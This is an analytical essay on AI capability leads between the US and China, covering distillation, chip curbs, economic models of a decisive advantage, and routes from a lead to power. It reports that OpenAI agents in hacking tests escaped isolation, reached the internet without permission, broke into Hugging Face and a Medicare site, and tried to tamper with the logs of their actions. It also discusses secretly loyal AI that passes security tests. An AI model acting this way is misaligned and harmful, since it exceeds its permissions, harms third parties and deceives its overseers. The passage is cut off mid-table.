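Leading developers have also become better at preventing distillation. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), improved safeguards partly explain why Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5. Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) says that Moonshot switched to those companies' models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. One developer's safeguards therefore achieve little if other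 developers' models of similar strength can still be distilled, and Longpre thinks that nobody can prevent distillation completely.

Stealing the model itself would be faster still. A model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A thief with a fast connection could copy it in several hours without knowing how it was built. The copy would match the leader's model on the day of the theft, then fall behind unless the thief kept stealing newer versions or had enough chips to use the stolen model for research.

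A follower can buy access to the leader's model and use it for research, as Whitfill suggests, from the day the model goes on sale. If the leader changes its methods every week, the follower benefits from all the changes made before that model but has to wait for the next release to benefit from later ones.

Most of these channels involve delays that wouldn't shrink just because the leader's research got faster, such as hiring, waiting for a release, or finding a weakness in a rival's security. A follower with its own automated researchers could shorten some of the other delays, particularly the time it takes to work out a method from hints.

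### Competing with a tenth of the chips

Followers have kept up despite having far fewer chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered three ways companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power could compete: inventing better methods, copying them, and training on the leaders' outputs. Any of these closes the gap only if it helps the smaller companies more than the larger ones.

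Epoch AI doubts that smaller companies can out-invent larger ones. A shortage of chips pushes smaller companies towards efficient methods, and they can take risks that would be very expensive in a huge training run. But larger companies can run more experiments and hire more of the best people, and they came up with the transformer, reasoning models and the scaling laws that guide how large to make a model. They can also copy smaller companies, especially those that publish their models. MiniMax and Z.ai spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they still had to do research even though they could copy larger companies.

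Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation could let a follower get several times as much out of its computing power, but not ten times as much. Some of its evidence is indirect. For example, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed other open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of the reason.

Kimi K2.5 is a useful check on this guess. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 2 points lower, yet Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, general progress over that time would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of about 1.7. After allowing for the slightly lower score, a factor of about five remains to be explained by distillation, clever engineering and errors in the estimates.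 That is consistent with "several times", but it doesn't show how much was due to distillation.

A tenfold difference in chips would matter more once AI did the research at both companies. By the reasoning in the previous section, ten times as many chips would then allow ten times as much research and about four times as much progress. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would fall three years further behind every year. Followers would therefore have to rely on learning from the leader even more than they do now.

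Epoch AI thinks the gap in computing power between the US and China has probably not changed much so far, which would explain why the lag has been steady. It thinks American companies' huge new data centres could widen that gap in the near term, and it doubts that Chinese models will get much closer to American ones in the next two or three years. The longer term is less certain, partly because China could make more of its own chips. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap in AI may already be widening.

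### Models that outsiders can't use

All the lags above are between public models. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Governments may also hold back releases.

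The real lag depends on how long each side keeps its models to itself:

real lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview in March 2026, but the company didn't open Mythos to the public until June 9 (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*), a delay of at least ten weeks. If leaders now wait three months to release a model and followers wait one, a lag of six months between their public releases means a real lag of eight. If a leader stopped releasing its best models, the public lag could fall to zero while the real lag kept growing.

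Some people worry that an intelligence explosion could go unseen if a company kept its best models for its own research. Suppose the company still released something every four months. If research ran at ten times the human-led pace, each release would contain what used to be more than three years of progress instead of four months, and rivals would see little between releases.

However, a company may be unable to go without the revenue for long. Several companies might also be automating their research at the same time. Secrecy would then hide the group's progress from outsiders but wouldn't put any one company far ahead. A project this large would also be difficult to hide completely, since thousands of employees would know that something unusual was happening. But rumours of great progress wouldn't be enough for rivals to catch up, because they would need the methods or the model.

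Tighter security would have a similar effect on followers. If leaders block distillation, keep their methods from most of their own staff, and protect their models from theft, a follower would have only its own research and whatever older models are on sale to work with.

### Fewer chips from abroad

Chinese companies have been able to use advanced American chips by renting them in data centres outside China. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required suppliers to get a licence before sending such chips to a data centre outside the United States if it provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s.

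That limit is low for a company training a leading model. If each H100 does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 750 of them would need more than seven months to train Kimi K2.5, and Kimi K3 is almost three times as large. A company could try to rent smaller amounts in several places, but training one model across distant data centres is harder.

The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if restrictions cut off all its access to computing power abroad. The same restrictions could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until 2027. Suppose each new Moonshot model is six months behind the leading models at release. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its lag grows to 12 months before the next release and averages nine. If it releases one every year, the lag grows to 18 months and averages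 12. The average lag would increase by more if having fewer chips also made each new model worse.

These early reports describe what might happen, and Chinese developers have got round earlier controls. Z.ai has released GLM-5.4 while it waits to finish GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. However, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* stresses that the American government and American AI companies are now acting at the same time. Distillation was one of the main ways to make up for a shortage of chips, so losing both chips and distillation should hurt more than losing either one.

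### From human-led to automated research

Followers' success so far counts strongly against Yudkowsky's old expectation that improvements would stay inside the system that made them. Companies with a tenth of the computing power have repeatedly matched the leaders within a year, usually sooner. They kept the lag roughly steady as the leaders' models began to improve faster, so they must have sped up too.

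Followers have stayed about six months behind the leaders, but that is less reassuring if research becomes far faster, because the same six months could then contain progress that would now take years. Followers also kept up while leaders sold their best models fairly quickly and anyone could rent large numbers of chips. Both conditions are now weakening.

The leaders have also had very little time in which their research was much more automated than everyone else's. The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from almost nothing to about a quarter only between February and August 2026. On hacking tests, GLM-5.2 in June was about as good as the Claude model from February. If followers use their own models in the same way, AI may only now be starting to lead a noticeable share of their work. Chinese developers are trying to automate their research too. Chow reports that Luo Fuli,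 who leads Xiaomi's AI model work, predicted at a conference in March that AI improving itself would be the field's main trend for the coming year. Whether the followers' share also rises to a quarter within six months would be better evidence about the coming years than the lags measured so far.

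## A model of when a lead grows or shrinks

The lags measured so far can't show whether a lead would keep growing once AI did most of the research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) explores this question with a mathematical model of two competing economies, a leader and a follower. Sytsma is an economist at RAND, an American policy research organisation.

In the model, the leader gets a temporary head start of three months to two years, after which the gap between its economy and the follower's either shrinks or keeps growing. If economic feedback widens the gap until the follower can't restore the balance, the leader has a "decisive economic advantage". A leader can be far ahead without this advantage, because its lead may be shrinking, or can have it while only slightly ahead.

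### Three gaps that affect one another

The technology gap is the difference in how good the two sides' AI is. The deployment gap is the difference in how much work AI does in each economy, and the hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and power available to run it. Each gap can widen the others. Companies use better AI more widely, wider use produces data that helps improve it, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But a hardware shortage would limit how widely the leader can use its AI.

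Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of zero means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader's level is twice the follower's, and 1.4 means it is four times the follower's. Doubling a gap therefore squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, and doubling the gap again makes it sixteenfold.

The technology and deployment gaps together determine the income gap. Suppose better technology makes the leader's workers, human and AI, twice as productive as the follower's, and AI also gives the leader three times as much labour per person. In this model, the leader's income per person ends up six times the follower's. If new factories and machines take years to build, the ratio starts at about 3.5 and rises to six as the leader builds them.

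### When better AI widens the technology gap

The technology gap, *x*, changes each year by:

d*x*/d*t* = φ + λ_x × *x* + β × *z*

φ is the leader's head start, which fades away. *z* is the deployment gap, and β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely. λ_x combines two opposing effects: better AI helps the leader improve its AI, and the follower copies the leader. (λ and β had other meanings in the earlier equation for research progress.)

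If nothing else affects the gap, it shrinks when copying is the stronger effect (λ_x is negative) and grows when research feedback is stronger (λ_x is positive). It halves in about five years at λ_x = −0.14 and doubles in about five years at +0.14.

Sytsma sets the highest value of λ_x with a short calculation:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5 per year

The 1.4 is the growth rate of software that doubles in efficiency every six months. Automated research makes software progress four times as fast, a figure based on Eth and Davidson's work, so the leader's speed increases by three times the old pace. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI in the economy, and that the leader keeps 25% of its extra speed as an advantage after rivals have copied what they can. The gap then doubles about every 16 months.

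A fourfold speedup is below the range of 5 to 20 times that seems reasonable for full automation. Sytsma doesn't calculate the result for a 20-fold speedup, but the same formula gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 19 × 1.4, or about 3.3 a year, which would double the gap in about two and a half months. The table below repeats the calculation for other amounts of copying.

| Share of the speedup that rivals can't copy | Time for the gap to double with a 4-fold speedup | With a 20-fold speedup |
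|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 5 weeks |
| 25% | 16 months | 2.5 months |
| 10% | 3.3 years | 6 months |
| 4% | 8 years | 16 months |
| 1% | 33 years | 5 years |

A 20-fold speedup of which rivals copy 96% has the same effect as Sytsma's fourfold speedup, of which they copy 75%. So the result depends as much on how much rivals copy as on the size of the speedup.

In the comments on a Forethought essay, Kokotajlo argued that people would still need months or years to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, even if the leader's research ran 100 times faster. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because a copier starts with more clues.

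Kokotajlo had been imagining a follower without comparable AI, while Davidson had been imagining one that had it. For a follower whose AI was six months behind, Kokotajlo expected copying to run faster than human speed but much slower than the leader's research. Davidson agreed that this could be too slow if progress were as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write. The share of the speedup that rivals can copy may therefore shrink as they fall further behind, but the formula keeps it fixed.

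### Extra speed or growing speed

The formula has a more basic problem. It calculates how much faster the leader improves than the follower. That difference would add the same amount to the gap every year, but Sytsma uses it as λ_x, which adds an amount proportional to the gap.

The difference is large for a 20-fold speedup. If the leader's technology starts out 1.5 times as good as the follower's and the gap grows by a fixed 3.3 a year, the leader's technology is about 42 times as good after a year. If 3.3 is instead λ_x, it is nearly 80,000 times as good. The second result is right only if the leader's speed advantage keeps growing in proportion to its lead, which a large speedup alone doesn't guarantee.

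The earlier equation for research progress gives a more direct estimate of λ_x. In Davidson and Houlden's middle case, each doubling of software efficiency makes progress about 3.5% faster. If both sides have automated their research and software improves at 20 times the old pace, λ_x is about 20 × 1.4 × 0.05 = 1.4 a year before any copying. The gap would double in six months, which is still very fast. But if *r*, the returns to research, is below 1, λ_x is negative, and the ratio between the two sides' software shrinks even if the follower copies nothing.

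### How quickly copying closes the gap

The next question is how much of that 1.4 copying would cancel. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies what would happen if the leader paused AI development while a follower continued. Gan's follower does its own research and also closes 10.6% of the gap each month by learning from the leader. If the leader improves at a steady speed *v*, the follower's own research adds *a*, and learning closes a share δ of the gap, the gap settles at:

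gap = (*v* − *a*) / δ

In the first section's example, the leader makes 20 years of progress a year, while the follower never automates its research and continues at the human-led pace. Without copying, the gap grows by 19 years of progress every year. With Gan's rate of copying, about 1.27 a year, the gap stops growing at about 15 years of progress, and the lag settles at about nine months.

That is a surprisingly good outcome for the follower, which would have to absorb 19 years' worth of the leader's progress every year to achieve it. Kokotajlo would say human engineers can't do that. Gan's formula is more believable if the follower has strong AI to help with the copying or can use the leader's model directly.

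Gan's 10.6% comes from assuming that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Sytsma's fastest rate of copying is 0.30 a year, less than a quarter of Gan's. Copying would cancel nearly all of the 1.4 estimated above at Gan's rate, but only about a fifth at Sytsma's. The steady lags of recent years don't show which rate is more accurate, because a follower that does a lot of its own research can stay six months behind without much copying.

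### Pulling ahead without an intelligence explosion

Sytsma's most distinctive claim is that a lead can become permanent even if λ_x is negative. Two other feedback loops could make this happen.

In the first, the leader learns from using AI widely, which improves the AI and leads to wider use. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a small version of this loop for chatbots. The developer releases a model, records millions of real conversations and uses a selection of them to train the next version. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes one for robots, which send back data from their work and then receive an improved control system.

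Let ρ measure how much better technology increases deployment, and let λ_z be the rate at which the deployment gap closes by itself, written as a negative number. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps shrink only if both of these conditions hold:

λ_x + λ_z < 0 and λ_x × λ_z > β × ρ

The first condition fails if research feedback is strong enough. The second can fail even when each gap would shrink on its own. If each would shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year, the left side of the second condition is 0.04, and the gaps grow if β and ρ are both above 0.2. If β is 0.2, using AI twice as widely raises the ratio between the two sides' technology by about 15% a year.

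Nobody has measured how strong this learning is across an economy. The chatbot in *CharacterFlywheel* becomes more engaging, but that may do little for AI research or most other work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to be hard to learn in a laboratory. If they are right, data from customers would matter more.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the second loop, in which a company with more computing power builds better models, attracts customers, and spends their payments on more computing power. Sytsma applies the same idea to countries. A shortage of hardware at first limits how widely the leading country can use its AI. But if that country has more money to spend on hardware, the shortage ends up holding back the follower for longer.

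If hardware limits deployment and other investment is quick, this loop keeps the gap growing when:

β × μ > λ_x × (λ_h + μ)

μ measures how much a higher income adds to spending on hardware, and λ_h is the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself, again a negative number. Sytsma varies μ from 0.003 to 0.1, corresponding to AI infrastructure spending of between 0.3% and 10% of a country's output. The table uses this condition to show how strong learning must be if the technology and hardware gaps would each shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year.

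| Spending on AI infrastructure, as a share of output | Learning needed (β) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0.6 |
| 2% | 1.8 |
| 0.3% | 13 |

Sytsma considers only values of β up to 1, so the last two rows are outside the model's range. This loop therefore needs spending on the scale of a war economy, strong learning, or slower copying than in this example. Even with 10% spending and a β of 0.9, the gap takes about four and a half years to double, so a follower would have much longer to respond than in an intelligence explosion.

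### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also pull ahead because its whole economy grows faster. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries began to grow much faster than the rest. In a 2025 Forethought essay, Davidson asks whether one country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output.

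Davidson expects growth to keep speeding up once AI and robots can do all the work, because an economy can then use its output to make more AI and robots. Most economists don't expect a large acceleration. But if it happened, the largest trading bloc would grow fastest, as an earlier section explained.

A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take the United States from about 25% to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

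No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips are especially hard to make alone. Cutting off trade might reduce output everywhere to a third of its previous level. But a country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled at least once a year, it would soon recover. It could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get a better deal.

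Davidson takes copying more seriously. AI can supply the thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. If several American companies sold similar AI, they would compete to work with, for example, German manufacturers, who could then build advanced robots in Germany and keep much of the profit. To prevent this, the American government would have to block a huge number of profitable sales.

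Members of a dominant bloc would also have to worry about one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

The lead might still be temporary, because others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever captured most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else. But if each country could claim resources only in proportion to its share of the economy, the leader would keep its advantage without increasing it.

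Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company with the only advanced AI might acquire factories and machines worth $1 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion elsewhere. If these doubled in number every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally expected doubling to take about a year soon after AI reached human level, which would be far too slow for the company to overtake the rest of the world. He later thought faster doubling was more plausible after a software intelligence explosion, but still considered it unlikely that one company would outgrow the world.

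Davidson's argument depends on growth that keeps speeding up, while Sytsma's reinvestment loop doesn't. Both allow a leader to pull away without the best research feedback, but both are much weaker if the leader's technology spreads quickly.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values for most of the inputs. The gap shrank in 21% of the runs. In 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which means the leader's income grew about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the other 28%, the gap was growing on its own but hadn't reached 100 times, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

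A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly changed how often the gap shrank. The gap reached a hundredfold in 39% of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, compared with 62% of runs with a two-year head start and fast investment.

Research was self-reinforcing, meaning that λ_x was positive, in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove the gap in 80 of the other 82 runs, and learning from deployment drove it in two. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing research and 14.5 years without it.

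These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ_x, so they aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about 62% of the runs, and in this model a positive λ_x always makes the gap grow. Cunningham and colleagues found that research feedback probably isn't strong enough to sustain itself yet, which suggests that λ_x is still negative, though their calculation is very uncertain.

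About 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing research reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of those without it. Someone who gave self-reinforcing research a 20% chance but accepted Sytsma's other ranges would therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time instead of 51%.

Other assumptions make extreme gaps easier to reach. The dynamics are linear, so λ_x stays the same for 20 years however large the gap becomes. Research feedback would probably weaken as software approached its limits. Followers might also close a larger share of a wide gap each year, because there would be more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that this could make the gap settle at a very large but finite size. Bostrom, however, argues that followers can fall too far behind to use the leader's methods, in which case they would close a smaller share of the gap.

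The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. If some work still needs people, extra AI adds less to output, so a large technology gap might produce a much smaller income gap. Sytsma shows that this wouldn't necessarily stop the gap from growing. The need for people would matter most early on, while they still did much of the work. The model also leaves out alliances and trade in goods and services, which are central to Davidson's argument.

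### Slowing the leader down

Sytsma then took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and had the follower intervene when the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower limits the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to build infrastructure. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to stop other countries from using the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and purchasing rules.

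| Follower's policy | Hundredfold gaps averted if research is self-reinforcing | Averted if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works better when it starts earlier. When research is self-reinforcing, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it starts while the income gap is still small. A follower that waits for proof that the gap is growing by itself may lose much of its chance to stop it.

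The two columns differ partly because of how Sytsma set up the test. Strong denial lowers λ_x by only 0.06, while λ_x can be as high as 0.5 when research is self-reinforcing. A policy that slowed the leader's research much more might work much better. The right-hand column also covers only about 80 runs.

The 20-year cutoff adds to the contrast, because a policy counts as a success if the gap stays below a hundredfold until year 20. The policy has to delay a hundredfold gap by more than ten years if it would otherwise have appeared in year 10, but by just over five if it would have appeared in year 15. Some of the successes in the right-hand column may therefore be only delays, although strong denial kept the gap below fiftyfold in 85.5% of those runs.

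A follower might also find strong denial hard to carry out. At present it is the leader, the United States, that restricts China's access to chips. Copying may be a more realistic response. In Sytsma's calculation of the highest λ_x, if the share of the speedup that rivals can't copy falls from 25% to 22%, the effect on λ_x is the same as that of strong denial. Halving the share has more than four times that effect.

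## How a capability gap could become power

At the top of the range estimated earlier, AI progress as a whole would be about 8.6 times as fast as before. A six-month lag would then amount to more than four years of progress at the old pace. But the leader would have only six months before a follower on the same path had AI as good as the leader has today. Much would therefore depend on what the leader could finish in that time. Six months is long enough to break into computers, which AI can do in minutes, but too short to build a weapons factory, which takes years.

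### Hacking

Hacking is the quickest way to use a lead in AI, because it needs only software, chips and a connection to the target. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) says that by March 2026, Anthropic's Mythos could hack about as well as a national government. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to prevent the security crisis it feared.

OpenAI then showed by accident what many agents can do together. It gave about 1,200 internal agents hacking tests to complete in isolation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recounts that the agents set up a message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) adds that OpenAI's agents got into a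 private Australian Medicare statistics site, and that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such behaviour.

Nobody at OpenAI had asked for these break-ins, so a developer that wanted to attack many organisations at once could probably do much more. However, these targets were easier to break into than military networks, many of which have no connection to the internet. The agents also ignored the limits OpenAI had set, so anyone hoping to use them as a weapon should worry about controlling them.

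Hacking alone rarely gives lasting control. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by working the switches by hand. The leading developer would probably gain more by breaking into rival developers' computers, where it could steal research or quietly sabotage training runs. That would extend its lead and give it more time to pursue other ways of gaining power.

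The leader can also use its AI to protect itself before anyone else has an equally good model. Anthropic recently delayed its next model and moved staff to security work, which helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A follower can do the same with older AI but would miss the weaknesses that only a better model can find. In the tests described earlier, followers were four to seven months behind in hacking, which is long enough for a serious attack.

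### Weapons and military planning

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest claim about military power. He expected a lead of one to three years in superhuman AI to be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months might suffice if AI improved quickly enough.

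The coalition had already built its weapons and trained its troops. With software alone, a leader could plan operations better, analyse satellite images faster and improve the guidance of the drones and missiles it already had. These gains could matter a lot in a war between similar forces, but new kinds of weapons also need materials, tests and factories.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests thinking about this delay in terms of how much faster fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft would progress if AI did all the intellectual work. If those fields made ten years of progress, at the old human pace, in each calendar year, and the rival's technology kept its old pace, the leader would get 25 years ahead in a little under three years. In six months it would get only four and a half years ahead. If the fields made two years of progress in each calendar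 year, the leader would need 25 years to match the coalition's advantage.

Aschenbrenner's claim is therefore plausible only if physical technology speeds up about tenfold and the rival doesn't get the same speedup. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives reasons why even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, including the time needed to run experiments and set up supplies of special materials. The leader also has to mass-produce any weapon it designs, often with parts from other countries. Those countries could refuse to sell if they feared what the leader was building.

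A rival with nuclear weapons is much harder to defeat than Iraq was. Aschenbrenner thought superhuman AI could overcome even a nuclear arsenal, by finding hidden submarines, sending swarms of tiny drones to disable missiles, and mass-producing interceptors. But the attack would have to work almost perfectly. If the rival has 300 warheads, and the leader destroys 95% of them on the ground and intercepts 80% of the rest, three still get through. If both figures rise to 98%, there is still about a one-in-nine chance that at least one gets through, assuming each warhead's fate is independent of the others'.

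The leader couldn't rehearse such an attack, and the rival could respond by building more warheads or preparing to launch them sooner. Most of Aschenbrenner's methods also need huge numbers of drones or interceptors, which software can't provide quickly. Nuclear weapons would probably protect a follower from conquest for at least the first few years. They would be much less useful against hacking or the loss of markets and allies, because a threat to start a nuclear war over those would be hard to believe.

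### Money and persuasion

A developer with the only AI able to do certain work could earn a great deal without building a factory. It would still need customers, and a government could tax the profits. It would also have to move chips from research to serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for research on better AI and 19% to serve customers. To serve three times as many customers, it would have to cut the research share to 26%.

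A country with more chips could have an advantage even if everyone had the same AI. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. If their AI were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to have several defend against each Chinese AI attacker. That advantage would last as long as the gap in chips did, even if China copied every improvement. However, the American chips belong to competing companies, and China might find it easier to pool its supply.

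Persuasion could help a leader get the consent that the other channels need, such as permission for a factory or a large government contract. AI can write to millions of voters or prepare arguments for one minister, but it still has to convince them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mentions targeted persuasion of important decision-makers as a danger if only a few people have the best AI. This is the hardest channel to judge because nobody can yet test how persuasive AI several years ahead of today's would be. A minister could ask a rival developer's AI for a second opinion, but the risk is greatest when officials already rely on the leader's AI for everyday briefings, since they might have little reason to check it.

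### Seizing power at home

Someone who wants to seize a government usually needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could make their cooperation unnecessary, even in an established democracy.

A head of state or a general could replace people who might refuse orders with AI systems that obey only that leader, even without better AI than other countries have. The government would first have to buy and install robots, drones and automated offices that can do those people's work. But replacing people could gradually become easier, because each job the government automates leaves one fewer person who could refuse.

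The head of an AI company has no army, but might build AI that is secretly loyal to them and sell it to the government, for example to control military robots. The hidden loyalty would have to go undetected in security tests, and the government would have to trust the system with weapons. Both would probably take years. Much of the danger is that a government rushing to keep up with a rival might skip the tests.

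A few senior people in a company or government could also keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade until they were powerful enough for a coup. This route depends most on the capability gap. Other developers with similar AI might detect the plot or help to stop it, but if one developer is years ahead, perhaps nobody outside it could. The plotters would still need enough people or machines to occupy buildings and enforce orders. They would also have to trust an AI capable of seizing power to hand it over to them.

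In their report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers check their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. That is easy while several companies have similarly capable AI. If one company pulled far ahead, a government would have to choose between using the best AI and spreading the risk across suppliers, and during a military crisis it might well choose the best AI.

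### A company is not a country

A company that leads in AI is still subject to government control. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend public access to its Mythos-class models, days after Mythos had opened to the public. Fable 5, one of the suspended models, then had the top score on one of the main indexes of AI ability. The models were unavailable for more than two weeks, according to The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

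*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing national security concerns. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) says the restrictions came after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that nobody had told the company why.

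Anthropic's AI gave it no way to resist the government, because its staff and offices are within the government's reach and it rents much of its computing power from other companies. A company years ahead would still need staff, offices and computing power. To defy its government openly, it would have to protect its data centres from the police, which takes more than software. It could much more easily gain influence over the government, or become so useful that officials didn't want to stop it.

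The government's power also had limits. It could stop Anthropic from offering Mythos, but it couldn't have built Mythos itself. To use a company's lead against another country, a government needs the company's staff to cooperate, or has to force them to and hope they still work well. It also has to notice the lead in time. If a company improved its methods at 20 times the human-led pace, it would make about a year of progress in two and a half weeks, roughly as long as the June restrictions lasted.

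It matters whether "the leader" means a company or a country. The United States could gain a lot of power from an American company's lead, but the company probably couldn't dominate other countries unless the government supported it or it had taken control of the government.

### Rivals who act first

A rival that sees a dangerous gap coming might try to prevent it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argued that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state could begin by spying on the project and secretly damaging its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply, and finally bomb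 the centres themselves. If every government expected this response, none would have much to gain from racing ahead alone.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. A rival would have to sabotage the leader's project before the leader had attacked anyone, based on a guess about research inside another country's companies. That guess becomes harder to make as the leading developers keep their best models private. The rival might act too late, or attack a project that was no threat.

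Sabotage by a rival might fail to stop the leader's research. Stuxnet, a computer worm, wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and carried on. An AI developer can keep copies of its models in several places and move its work to other data centres. Bombing enough data centres to hold back the research could start a war with a nuclear-armed country, so the leader might not believe a threat to do it. Because the leader's defences would improve along with its AI, the rival would have a reason to strike early, which makes the standoff less stable.

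Still, sabotage can be useful even if it only delays a project. Stopping the leader's research for three months would halve a six-month lag. Secret attacks on training runs seem much more likely than bombing, since the attacker can deny them and the damage may look like an ordinary failure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that countries decide in advance whether and how they would deter a rival from rapidly expanding automated research. It also suggests sharing information about incidents, which could stop a country from mistaking an accident for an attack.

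### Seeing inside automated research

Governments can't respond to a gap they don't know about. The same paper, published in September 2026 by researchers including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, therefore proposes that governments consider requiring companies to report on their automated research. The reports would cover how much of the work AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how companies supervise the AI systems they use internally. Governments could also place independent inspectors inside the companies.

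Such reports would help a government notice that one of its companies was pulling away, which public models might not reveal. They would do less for foreign rivals, who would see the reports only if the government shared them. Sharing them could calm a rival that had overestimated the leader's progress, but it could also alarm one that had underestimated it.

### Making everyone wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlines a law that would also slow the research. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block dangerous models, including ones a company used only internally. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

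The part most relevant to leads is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model, a company couldn't use it to improve future ones. To see how this would affect a race, suppose each new model takes 12 months of research at the human-led pace. The model in use at the start makes research twice as fast, and each later one doubles the speed again. During a two-month wait, the company keeps using its older models. The follower starts three months after the leader.

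| Model | Leader finishes, no wait | Leader finishes, with the wait | Follower finishes if it also waits | Follower finishes if it doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
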